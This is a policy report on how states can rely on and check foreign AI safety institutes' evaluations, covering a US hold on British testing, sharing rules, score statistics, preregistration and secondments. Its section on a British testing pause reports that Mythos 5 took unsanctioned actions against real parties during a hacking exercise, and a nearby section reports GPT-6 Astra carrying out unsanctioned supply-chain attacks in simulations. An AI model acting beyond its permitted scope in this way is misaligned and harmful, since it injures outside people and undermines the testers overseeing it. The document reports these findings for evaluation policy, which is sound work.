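The US government also has powers over American companies that Britain lacks, and it used them in June. Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block many requests about hacking and biology, while Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. The Commerce Department warned that users could get round the safeguards in the version 5 models, and the Trump administration restricted exports of both, in effect barring foreigners from using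 them. Two weeks later, the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a letter described in a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

The White House also made requests that had no legal force. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, reported that the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. In July, CNBC reported that the government was now deciding who could use the developers' restricted models, although the White House called participation "voluntary" (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). A company that received a request in September knew that the same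 government had recently cut off foreign users by order.

### What happened in September and October

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit the model to UK AISI while giving similar American organisations access, a decision that raised fears of protectionism. Jones (2026) wrote in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release.

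Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to "a set of US organisations" and working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Neither statement settles whether Anthropic or the US government decided to limit access. The Cabinet Office would say only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

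The wider request became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico relied on a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. The request is well attested because officials of both governments described it, but all of them spoke anonymously.

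On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. The president's representatives and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by early December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network UK AISI had built for hacking tests. This fits the Telegraph's report because it shows that British testers were working with new OpenAI models again, though it doesn't show that they had them before release.

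Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the hold may have been longer. By the time the Telegraph reported the reversal, British testers had gone without Anthropic's strongest model for about 40 days, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1. Reuters' account of the reversal named no models, so it is unclear from that account whether Britain could now receive Mythos 5.1.

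Britain had few ways to respond while the hold lasted. Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out that giving the institute a right to test models would require legislation. By the time the White House reversed the hold, the British government was preparing to push for tougher AI security and for international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

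### A queue or a refusal

The senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The first was "because they're American companies", and the official claimed that the US already followed this policy for every new frontier model. The second was that the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. By this account, British access was delayed rather than refused.

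Much of the evidence supports that reading. Anthropic's announcement promised wider access as soon as possible, and the administration dropped the request within weeks. The security reason is also sensible, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first. Most governments would want to repair their own systems before giving others access.

Some details fit less well. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had all launched on 22 September. If American testers had finished with these models by then, Britain had no reason to wait. If they had not, the companies had released the models to the public before Britain's official testers could get special access to them. Making Britain wait for American testers to finish would make sense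 only for versions with fewer safeguards, which the public could not use.

The claim of a consistent policy is also doubtful. UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release on 3 September, according to Jones, even though OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as "critical". American officials may have reviewed Astra first and then cleared it for Britain. If they did not, the policy either began later or did not apply to every company.

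Even a delay counts as strategic withholding if the home state gains from going first, and here the US gained time to secure its own systems. The motive was defensible and the harm was probably small. But a relying state could not have known in September that the wait would be short, because none of the reported statements gave an end date or a test the models had to pass first.

How much a delay harms the relying state depends on the decision it has to make. Suppose a developer normally gives testers a model three weeks before release. If Britain has to wait 17 days for an American review, it has four days left, which is too little for careful elicitation. A central bank that wanted to strengthen its defences before the release would lose most of its warning time, while a health ministry six months away from signing a contract would lose almost nothing.

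### Losing access is different from losing findings

UK AISI kept publishing during the hold. On 28 September, four days after the Politico report, it published results from testing GPT-6 Astra in simulations. It found that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software the target depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The White House request limited what British testers could examine next, but they could still criticise an American model they had already examined.

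American testers could get the new models, but US CAISI had published no assessment of a named American model since its renaming in 2025. British testers were willing to publish but lacked the newest models, so a third state that relied on both countries had no published assessment of those models from either.

Withheld access is easier to detect than a withheld finding. An institute knows when it has not received an expected model and can tell its allies or the public, whereas the people who know about a withheld finding are usually the ones keeping it secret. A relying state can therefore learn a good deal by asking an institute whether it received a particular model, when, and with which safeguards switched off.

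The hold also shows why counting evaluators can be misleading. A government that controls several institutes' access to models limits what a relying state can learn from them as surely as if it could stop them all from publishing. Britain can hire its own testers, write its own tasks and publish whatever it likes, but it still gets no results on a model that stays in the United States.

Average coverage would hide the problem, because governments are most likely to restrict the most dangerous models. Suppose UK AISI receives nine of every ten new American models before release, and the one it misses is always the best at hacking. Its coverage would be 90%, but a state worried about attacks on its power grid would have no British result for the model most relevant to that threat.

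Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that UK AISI is well placed to be an honest broker, partly because it belongs to neither AI superpower. The hold supports only part of that argument, because British testers may have no stake in an American company's success but still need American permission to test its unreleased models. The Astra findings suggest that this dependence has not silenced them.

### Thurnherr's categories and the case for secrecy

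The hold broke no clear promise to the Network, whose members had agreed to share only "as appropriate". That commitment covers only what institutes share with each other and doesn't guarantee that companies will give all of them access. The April 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes went further by including shared access to models. But the institutes made that agreement, and the September request came from the White House.

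Thurnherr proposed three levels of sharing for the British and American institutes, based on whether a piece of information contains company secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or harm national security. If the answer to both questions is no, sharing the information is a "No Brainer". If the answers are unclear, it is a "Gray Area". If the answer to either is clearly yes, the information is "High Trust", which means keeping it from the Network by default.

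| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents |
| "Gray Area" | Detailed test methods, capability forecasts, results shared after a model's release |
| "High Trust" | Results shared before release, access before release, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

The same test result can move from "High Trust" before a model's release to the "Gray Area" once the model is public. The framework therefore implies a wait for allies, but does not say how long it should be. Thurnherr also wrote about what Britain and the US should share with everyone else, assuming that Britain was one of the countries with privileged information, but in September 2026 the White House treated Britain more like one of the countries without it.

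The case for secrecy is strong, especially before release. Each additional institute that holds a model or its test results is another place they could leak from. If each institute independently has a 2% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten. Thurnherr adds that test results can point hostile groups towards promising lines of research, and that methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities can help people who want to misuse them.

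If a developer stopped cooperating because it no longer trusted an institute with its secrets, the institute's own government would also lose its early warning. A relying state that demanded every pre-release result could therefore end up with fewer results. It has a stronger case for requesting a short statement saying that a test took place and whether the testers found a serious danger, which would reveal far less than the full results.

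### The British pause

A test in Britain that summer had shown that access carries risks even when the testers are competent. In a hacking exercise, UK AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's hacking safeguards were off, and the testers had given the model internet access, as they routinely did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

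UK AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It promised to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests as they ran, and review how it designed evaluations and their environments. On 1 October, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work.

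If the pause began when the institute disclosed the incident, it lasted about eight weeks, more than three times as long as the 17 days between the reports of the hold and its reversal. No government had asked for the pause, and the institute gained no national advantage from it. Yet for a foreign ministry waiting for British results on the most dangerous hacking abilities, the pause and the hold would have had much the same effect, a period without new results. The difference was that UK AISI announced its pause, explained it and listed what had to change before the tests resumed.

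Even if British testers had received Mythos 5.1, the pause might have kept them from running the full set of tests. When Anthropic launched the model, they had suspended their riskiest hacking tests because of its predecessor. The official who spoke to Politico gave other reasons for the hold, and the pause did not stop the institute from testing Astra. Still, the pause is another reason not to attribute every missing British result from that month to the White House.

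Anthropic launched the new model without British testing four weeks after UK AISI described the previous model's misbehaviour, and a more suspicious reader could see this as a penalty for disclosure. Only the timing supports that reading, and on 23 October the company and the institute published their separate analyses of the incident together. Anthropic had also acted on disclosures of this kind. In its *System Card* (2026) for the new model, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in hacking evaluations. An outside tester that publishes bad news can therefore change the developer's own risk assessment, which relying states read.

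### What the four hedges would have changed

Consulting more institutes would have done little to help Britain. The reported request named only UK AISI, but the reason given, that the developers were American, applied equally to institutes in Tokyo, Singapore and Canberra. The outside tester of the new Anthropic model was METR, an American nonprofit. It agreed with Anthropic that the model posed a low risk of speeding up AI research by itself. A third state could have used that as a second opinion on one danger, but it was no substitute for a British test of the model's hacking ability, and METR is also under US jurisdiction.

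Joint testing could have helped Britain if British staff had taken part in the American review. Both governments would then have learned the results at the same time, and Britain would not have had to wait its turn. The two institutes had assessed Kimi K3 together in July, but that was a Chinese model, which the White House had less reason to keep from an ally. A joint review would have helped a third state only if one of the two governments had shared the results. The Network's own exercises take months and conceal the models' names, so they could not have been a substitute.

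A British employee on secondment to the American testing team might have learned how the review was going and when it was likely to end. But the United States would still have controlled what that person could see and report, and it had good reason to be strict while it was keeping the model from Britain. A third state with an employee at UK AISI would probably have gained more. That employee could have noticed by 1 September that Mythos 5.1 had not arrived, eight days before the trade press covered it and more than three weeks before the wider request became public. The state would still have had no test results, but it would have known that Britain's silence about the model was not a sign that it was safe.

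A tester cannot get results on a model it does not have, even with a published methodology, but somebody else can use that methodology to run the tests. UK AISI could have given its tasks and scoring rules to METR or US CAISI and asked for the transcripts. Britain would have had to trust an American body to run the tests properly, but it could still have chosen the tasks and scored the answers itself. This would have worked only for tests that the institute was willing to share. A third state would have benefited more from a simple public record of which models UK AISI had received and when, because it could have seen from an empty entry for Mythos 5.1 that the institute did not have the model.

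### Sources that would survive a hold

A company is at least formally free to refuse a request, but not an export order. A relying state that wants a source beyond the home government's control should therefore ask how a request like September's and an order like June's would each affect that source.

| Source | Under a request | Under an export order |
|---|---|---|
| Early access that the developer grants voluntarily | Likely to stop | Stops |
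| A released model that testers use as ordinary customers | Continues | Stops |
| An open-weight model that testers have downloaded | Continues | Continues |
| The EU's legal power to demand access | Continues for models on the EU market | Uncertain |
| An access clause in a government contract | Depends on the wording | Probably stops |
| The developer's own published results | Continues | Probably continues |

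Testing as an ordinary customer is the easiest fallback. Fable 5.1 was generally released on the same day as Mythos 5.1 and is the same underlying model, so British testers could study it without special permission. But its safeguards would have blocked many of their hacking and biology tests. The results would show what most customers can do with the model, but not what a criminal could do after getting round the safeguards.

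Open-weight models protect best against losing access, because nobody can easily recall a copy that testers have already downloaded. The review process that American officials were finalising in August covers only "closed" models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). However, UK AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so a state that tested only open-weight models would learn of a new danger months after closed models first posed it. An open-weight model is also as easy to withhold before release as any other.

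A legal power to demand access doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them to check compliance or investigate serious risks. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That penalty would give a company a good reason to decline an informal American request to withhold access. An American order would be harder to resolve, since the company could not obey both the order and the Commission, and might withdraw the model from Europe.

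The Act also applies only to models that companies place on the EU market, and Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 just to organisations in the US. European regulators would have had a much stronger claim to test Fable 5.1, which was on general sale. Such a law therefore protects a relying state best once its own citizens can use a model, and least in the weeks before release, when a warning is most useful. A small country that copied the law would have less leverage than the EU, because a developer would lose little by leaving its market.

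A government that buys AI can make access a term of the contract instead. The contract could require the developer to let a named evaluator test every version it supplies, with the safeguards off where necessary, and allow the government to suspend payment if that access ends. Several small states could buy together so that suspending payment would put more pressure on the developer. The clause would cover only the models they buy, and the developer would almost certainly insist on an exception for export controls.

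Developers would find it easier to accept a duty to give notice. The contract could require the company to tell the buyer within two days if any government asked it to restrict the evaluator's access. An American order could forbid even this notice, but a request like the one in September could not. With such a clause, the buyer would have learned of the hold from the company instead of from Politico.

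## What published methodology can and cannot reveal

A relying state can read a foreign institute's published reports even if it has no contract with a developer and no staff inside the institute. How thoroughly it can check those reports depends on what the institute disclosed about its methods.

### What a reader needs to check a result

Readers need to know the purpose of a test because it affects the scores. A tester who wants to find the worst a model could do will rewrite the instructions until the model succeeds at the task, while one who wants to know how it treats ordinary customers will not change them. Readers also need the tasks, or a description detailed enough to judge whether the tasks measure what the headline result is supposed to show.

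A model's name doesn't show which version was tested. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends that researchers running behavioural experiments on AI models state the exact version. For models reached over the internet, they should add the date of access, because providers can change a model without renaming it. For open-weight models, they should give a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that a developer may have a reason to submit one version for testing and sell another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing else about it.

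Elicitation is harder to check because most of the work does not appear in the final report. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, and a researcher could have published any of these results without writing anything false.

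The same thing can happen when institutes compare models. Suppose fifteen prompts are equally good and chance moves each score independently by a typical 3.8 points. The highest score will then be 6 or 7 points too high on average. If an institute kept the best of fifteen scores for a domestic model but tried only one prompt on a foreign model, it would on average report a gap of that size between two equal models. Readers could discover this only if the institute said how many prompts it had tried on each.

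The reader also needs to know who or what graded the answers, how uncertain each score is, what interest the evaluator has in the outcome, and which tests the institute ran but did not report. Information about unreported tests is usually the hardest to obtain.

### Why 83 and 87 may be the same score

In July 2026, Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, published its AI safety institute's advice on disclosure, *What information should AI evaluators share?* The advice gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The score might well be different if the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly has an interval of about 79% to 92%, so most of the two ranges overlap.

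It is better to calculate an interval for the difference between two models' scores than to compare their separate intervals, which can overlap even when one model is better. If the models answered separate sets of 100 questions, the interval for the second model's 4-point lead runs from −6 to +14, so the first model could easily be the better one. Each model would have to answer about 610 questions for a 4-point lead to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

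Results for each question help compare two models when both answered the same questions. In the most favourable case, the second model correctly answered all 83 questions that the first model got right, plus four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four questions would be equally likely to go to either model, and all four would go to the same model one time in eight. So even in this case, a ministry that bought the second model because of its score would have little evidence for its choice.

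### What the guidance covers

The Network's February 2026 consensus already included the principle that others should be able to replicate results. According to UK AISI, members also agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before developing or running it, report each evaluation separately, and include uncertainty estimates. Evaluators should also check for faults, for example by reading transcripts, and make their main findings clear to non-specialists. Members did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. Their list does not cover conflicts of interest, how institutes choose models, or unpublished tests.

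In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which is much more detailed than its earlier guidance. The Network advises evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. They should label each run as debugging, development or final testing, and note who hosted the model and whether its safeguards were on. They should also keep full logs of what the model did and how an automated judge graded it. The Network says such records let others judge whether a test was fair, but it doesn't tell evaluators to publish the logs.

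The Network also wants testers to tune prompts on tasks that don't count toward the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the final test. This split prevents the fifteen-prompt problem, but it makes small benchmarks very imprecise. On a 40-task benchmark such as Cybench, the final score would come from 8 to 12 tasks, so one extra success would raise it by roughly 8 to 13 percentage points. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks in each set usually matters more.

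The document covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out agent tests, red-teaming (attacking a model's safeguards) and the interpretation of results. A relying state would therefore find little guidance for checking the hijacking and jailbreaking tests in American reports or the simulated network attacks in British ones, and none for checking a claim that a model is eight months behind. The Network notes that many of the document's practices also suit agent tests, and UK AISI announced in July that members would give agents particular attention next.

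The American guidance on which the Network built goes further on reporting. On 30 January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) presented a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for comment. The draft's practices are voluntary and cover only automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends including confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against applying a benchmark result beyond its intended scope. The draft also treats the choice of whether to allow internet access during a test as particularly consequential, since a model may look up the answers.

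Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who had studied 14 leading models, endorsed the draft's suggestions that evaluators consider publishing results for each task and release transcripts. The researchers wanted NIST to go further and treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety. When they read transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores did not show. They also objected to scores based on a single run, because a single run can't show whether an agent that succeeds 70% of the time fails on the same tasks every time, which a hospital could work around, or on different ones each time, which it could not.

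ISED covers two subjects that the February consensus left out or left open. Evaluators should disclose their relationship with the model's developer or deployer, and they should fit the level of detail to the audience, which ISED calls selective disclosure. The public should get enough to understand a result. Trusted parties, such as governments and designated evaluation networks, can receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it.

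The advice on conflicts of interest is aimed mainly at private testers. A government institute with no financial tie to a developer could honestly declare no conflict of interest, even if its government wants that developer to win export markets. ISED's wording also mentions the evaluator's "interests in the evaluation", which a strict reader could take to include national interests. NIST in effect declared such an interest when it announced that US CAISI will advocate for American interests in the Network, but a reader who sees only the centre's test results would not know this.

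Selective disclosure also lets evaluators withhold information for strategic reasons. ISED recommends that an evaluator who withholds a dangerous dataset describe how it was built and validated, and perhaps supply invented examples. It doesn't ask the evaluator to record each omission and the reason for it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a set of standards proposed in 2026, includes that step by combining levels of disclosure with documented exceptions for hazardous information. An institute could still give a false reason, but the reason would have to be specific, and an ally could question it.

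ISED also points evaluators to a report template from US CAISI, while warning that rigid templates can encourage gaming. A template makes omissions within a report easier to spot, because readers notice an empty box more readily than a missing paragraph. But institutes fill in templates only for tests they have decided to report, so completed templates can't show which tests went unreported.

### Three government reports compared with the list

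US CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is one of the more detailed government evaluations of a named model. The table compares its contents with what a reader would need.

| Item | Present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A comparison with leading American models | The decisions that the results should inform |
| Tasks | Nine named benchmarks | The contents of the two non-public ones |
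| Version and settings | Reasoning levels, and the chips and settings used for V4 | V4's hash, and access dates for the American models |
| Elicitation | Type of agent and token budgets | Settings tried and dropped, and attempts per task |
| Scoring | The method for combining benchmarks | How the centre graded open-ended science answers |
| Uncertainty | Margins for overall ability | Margins for single benchmarks and for the eight-month lag |
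| Conflicts of interest | – | Any statement |
| Unreported tests | A statement that the centre chose its benchmarks in advance | The dated plan, and whether it ran security tests |

The last row matters most. US CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek covered hijacking, jailbreaking and political narratives as well as capability. The V4 report covers only capability and cost, and it doesn't mention whether the centre repeated the other tests. The centre may have run out of time, kept the results for American agencies, or found something it preferred not to publish. A relying state that wants to know whether V4 is easier to hijack than earlier DeepSeek models would have to ask the centre.

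The published numbers allow some checks. V4's overall score was 51 points above that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model in the cost comparison. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin on that difference is about 54 points, so the centre was right to call the models similar. The hacking score is harder to judge because V4 attempted only some of the benchmark's 285 tasks, and the centre doesn't say how many. A score of 32% would have a margin of about 5 points either way if V4 had attempted all 285, and about 9 if it had attempted a simple random sample of 100.

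The conclusion also depends heavily on tests that outsiders can't easily repeat. V4 fell well behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on only three of the nine benchmarks, and on the other six both models averaged between 87% and 88%. Two of the three where it trailed are not public, and the third is the hacking benchmark, which the centre built itself. Most of the other six may be too easy to separate good models, or V4's developer may have trained it on material resembling the public tests. Private tests are meant to reveal such training, so they give better evidence about a model, but they also make the tester harder to check. Readers also can't rule out that the centre chose tasks that suited American models.

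Two other reports are more informative about effort and failed tests, where the V4 report is thin.

| Item | UK AISI on open-weight models | Japan on GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | Five on the short tasks | One |
| Elicitation | A statement that open-weight models got no special effort | Scores before and after three changes of settings |
| Failed or earlier tests | Internal results from 2025, disclosed in 2026 | A failed first run and what the logs showed |

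The Japanese institute's disclosure is the most useful of the three because readers can see how much its settings changed GLM-5.3's score. If the institute had published only the corrected score, it would have looked more competent, but states relying on its evaluation would have learned much less about how fragile such scores are.

### Which biases disclosure exposes

Readers can detect biased scoring if the institute publishes its grading rules and a sample of transcripts, since anyone who knows the language and the subject can regrade the answers. They can detect unequal settings by comparing each model's token budget, number of attempts and safeguards. If the full results are published with the summary, readers can also check the summary for slanted framing. In the Network's third joint exercise, readers who compared the two could find that the summary had mixed up two models.

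Published methodology only partly reveals unequal elicitation. A report may show that every model had the same agent and budget, yet testers may have spent a year developing that agent on domestic models. The Network's list of discarded settings would reveal some of this if institutes published it, but not how well the staff already knew a particular model.

Disclosure reveals nothing about models that an institute never tested or results that it never published. For example, in March NIST (2026) gave its advisory committee an overview of US CAISI's testing. It lists two DeepSeek reports under the heading "Rapid-fire Evaluation of PRC Frontier Models", but none under another heading that covers assessments of models' dangerous capabilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. A foreign government can learn from the overview that the centre does these assessments, but not which models it has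 assessed or what it found.

### Registering tests in advance

An institute can show which results are missing by registering a dated plan for each test before it sees any results. The plan names the model, tasks, settings and scoring rules. If the register listed twelve American models and eight Chinese ones, and the institute had published results for only three of the American models but all eight Chinese ones, other governments could ask about the remaining nine. If the register were complete, they would also know that the institute had not tested any model missing from it.

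Psychologists adopted registration after a large project in 2015 repeated published studies. Vaccaro recounts that 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did. Registered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results. This suggests that registration reduces selective reporting, although researchers who register their work may also already be more careful. Medicine has had a public register of clinical trials since 2000. Many sponsors still publish late or never, but outsiders can use the register to count the missing results.

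The Network's July document mentions registration only in its glossary, as best practice. Under the glossary's definition, staff document, review and approve the experiments and draft reports before they start work on the model, but they don't have to lodge the plan with anyone outside the institute. An institute could therefore meet the definition and later drop an unwelcome test without outsiders knowing. Outsiders also can't verify US CAISI's statement that it committed to its benchmarks in advance.

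Openly registering a test of an unreleased model would reveal the company's plans, and publishing the details of a hacking test would help developers train for it. An institute can avoid both problems by first publishing only a hash of its plan and releasing the plan itself later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The institute could still register ten sealed plans and open only the most flattering one, so it would have to number its entries and open all of them by a fixed date, with dangerous details removed.

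Testers can also run a test privately, look at the result and only then register the test. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and which models researchers tried beforehand, but a dishonest institute could leave the private run out of its answer.

### Logging every run

A complete log would make such omissions harder. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes tamper-evident logs of the main steps in a study. In a common design, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so nobody can delete or alter an old entry without breaking the chain. Readers could count the failed runs, see whether domestic models got more attempts, and check when the testers changed a setting.

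Full transcripts are dangerous to publish if they contain working attacks or instructions for weapons. A log of the date, model, settings and score of each run would leak much less and still expose unequal effort. Keeping this log takes little work, because testing software such as Inspect already records most of these details. Developers may object to a record that shows when an institute had their unreleased model, so the institute might have to delay publishing those entries.

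A log cannot show runs that testers made outside it. For a closed model, the developer's usage records would show roughly how many requests the institute had sent, and an auditor could compare that number with the log. The developer would have to cooperate, and it might share the institute's interest in hiding a bad result. If the institute ran an open-weight model on its own computers, an auditor could check the log only against the institute's own records of computer use.

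### Reruns by trusted states

Neither a plan nor a log proves that a score is right. The strongest check is for another state to run the tests again, including held-out tests, which evaluators keep secret so that developers can't train on them. A few reruns would deter a lot of bias. If an institute published 20 results in a year and slanted four of them, an ally that repeated five of the 20 at random would have a 72% chance of including at least one slanted result. Whether the ally recognised the slant would depend on how large it was and how precise the test was.

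ISED warns that developers can use a released part of a test to generate similar training data, so evaluators have to hold back a large share of the test to keep it valid. If another state reran the withheld tests, a leak could spoil them and help criminals, so the home institute will probably offer them only to close allies, which are also the states most likely to share its bias.

The risk that a rerun will expose test questions depends on the type of model. A tester who sends questions to a closed model may expose them to its developer. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why testers of OpenAI's o3 used the "semi-private" questions of the ARC-AGI benchmark instead of its fully secret set. The first test of a closed model has already exposed the questions to its developer, so a rerun mainly adds the risk that the second institute will leak them. A state can download an open-weight model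 and run the tests on its own computers, where the developer never sees the questions. Reruns are therefore safest for open-weight models, which are also the easiest to obtain.

An ally can write its own tests on the same subject instead of borrowing them, but the comparison is then less precise. If each institute uses its own 150 tasks and the model solves about half, chance alone could make the two scores differ by up to 11 points. The comparison would therefore reveal a large distortion, such as Japan's first score for GLM-5.3, but not a bias of 4 or 5 points.

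A neutral body could also keep the tests and run them for several governments. NIST launched a programme of this kind on 27 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it scores models on data that developers can't see, starting with quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. The method would suit a foreign check well, but US CAISI is also part of NIST. A relying state that wanted protection from American bias would need a body outside the US to run a similar programme.

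### Whether a state without testers can use a published method

A government with no testers can't rerun the tests, but it can still do some useful checks. One statistician could have calculated the margins for the 83% score and the V4 report in an afternoon. An official with no technical training could list which models an institute has covered, note that all of them come from one country, and ask whether the tests included the national language.

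Comparing results across testers takes somewhat more skill. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes EveryEvalEver, a shared format and public database that holds more than 22,000 results. An analyst who saw that one institute's score was far below the others would know to ask about its settings. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) offers public bodies a structure for making such comparisons. Both would help a ministry to find odd results, but not to determine which tester was right.

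Judging which published settings matter takes someone who has run AI evaluations. The settings behind Japan's first GLM-5.3 score included whether the software sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it. If the institute had published that setting along with the faulty score, an economist in a finance ministry would have had no reason to think it mattered, but a tester might have spotted the problem within an hour. A small state therefore needs at least occasional access to such a person, perhaps at a university, a neighbouring country's institute, or an office funded by several governments. That person should not depend on the evaluator for work.

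Publication also helps states that can't read the technical details, because others will check them. When US CAISI publishes a method for testing a Chinese model, the model's developer has a strong incentive to look for mistakes, as do academics and rival institutes. CAISI's staff know this when they choose their settings. The relying state gets some of the benefit of this scrutiny without employing anyone to do it, provided it notices the objections and can judge which are serious.

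Selective disclosure weakens this protection. The people with the strongest motive to find fault with an American test of a Chinese model are in China, and no American institute would include them among its trusted parties. Excluding them is reasonable for dangerous tests, but a relying state should give less weight to a result that only the evaluator's allies could examine than to one that its critics could also examine.

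## What seconded national staff can see and report

A relying state that places one of its experts inside a foreign institute can learn about choices the institute leaves out of its published reports, and the expert comes home knowing how to run evaluations. The institute's staff may also take more care to treat models equally when working beside a foreigner. How much the expert can tell their own government depends on the terms of the secondment.

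### Trainees, evaluators and observers

Governments use the word "secondment" for different jobs. A trainee comes mainly to learn. A working evaluator joins the host's team, runs tests and scores answers. An observer watches how the host chooses, runs and reports its tests, and has a right to tell the sending government what they see.

| | Trainee | Working evaluator | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
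| Likely access | Tools and released models | The tests that the host assigns | Records of all tests, if the host agrees |
| Works for | The host, under supervision | The host | The sending state |
| Brings home | Skills | Skills and a better reading of published results | Agreed facts about unpublished work |

A working evaluator sees the most detail, but only on a few evaluations. Suppose an institute runs 20 evaluations a year and slants four of them. An evaluator who joins three at random has a 51% chance of working on at least one slanted evaluation. But the host normally assigns the work, so it could keep the evaluator off all four. An observer with access to the records of all 20 would not depend on those assignments, but one person reading so many logs would miss things that a team member would notice.

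No AI institute seems to offer an observer's post of this kind, but the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for one. A state that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" and send an observer, who can stay in contact with the sending state's embassy. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report must then record the refusal. No state has ever demanded such an inspection, so the arrangement is untried. An AI institute could still copy the rule about refusals with little effort or expense.

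### What exists among AI institutes

At least three published agreements mention staff exchanges between AI institutes, and Britain is a party to all of them. In April 2024, the British and American institutes said only that they intended to "explore personnel exchanges", according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The US Department of Commerce described the plan just as tentatively. The following month, the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) listed "a new secondments initiative". Britain's 2026 agreement with Australia will "open the door to staff exchanges", according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*.

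The published summaries of these agreements give no number of posts, start date or terms of access, and there seems to be no public record of a secondment under any of them. The institutes may have exchanged staff without announcing it, but other governments still have no published terms to copy. Canada's institute has also pledged $1 million for research with its British counterpart, as BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported, but a research grant doesn't let Canadian staff watch British testers choose their settings.

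Singapore, Japan and Kenya have all worked with foreign institutes in the Network's joint tests, but there seems to be no public record of secondments to or from their institutes. There also seems to be no record of any for India, which is not a member of the Network.

The EU AI Office has the best-documented posts. In the summer of 2024, the European Commission sought 20 seconded national experts for the office: six technology specialists, seven legal officers and seven policy specialists. The posts were for one year, extendable up to four. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2025) advertised another post, for 24 months from the second quarter of 2026.

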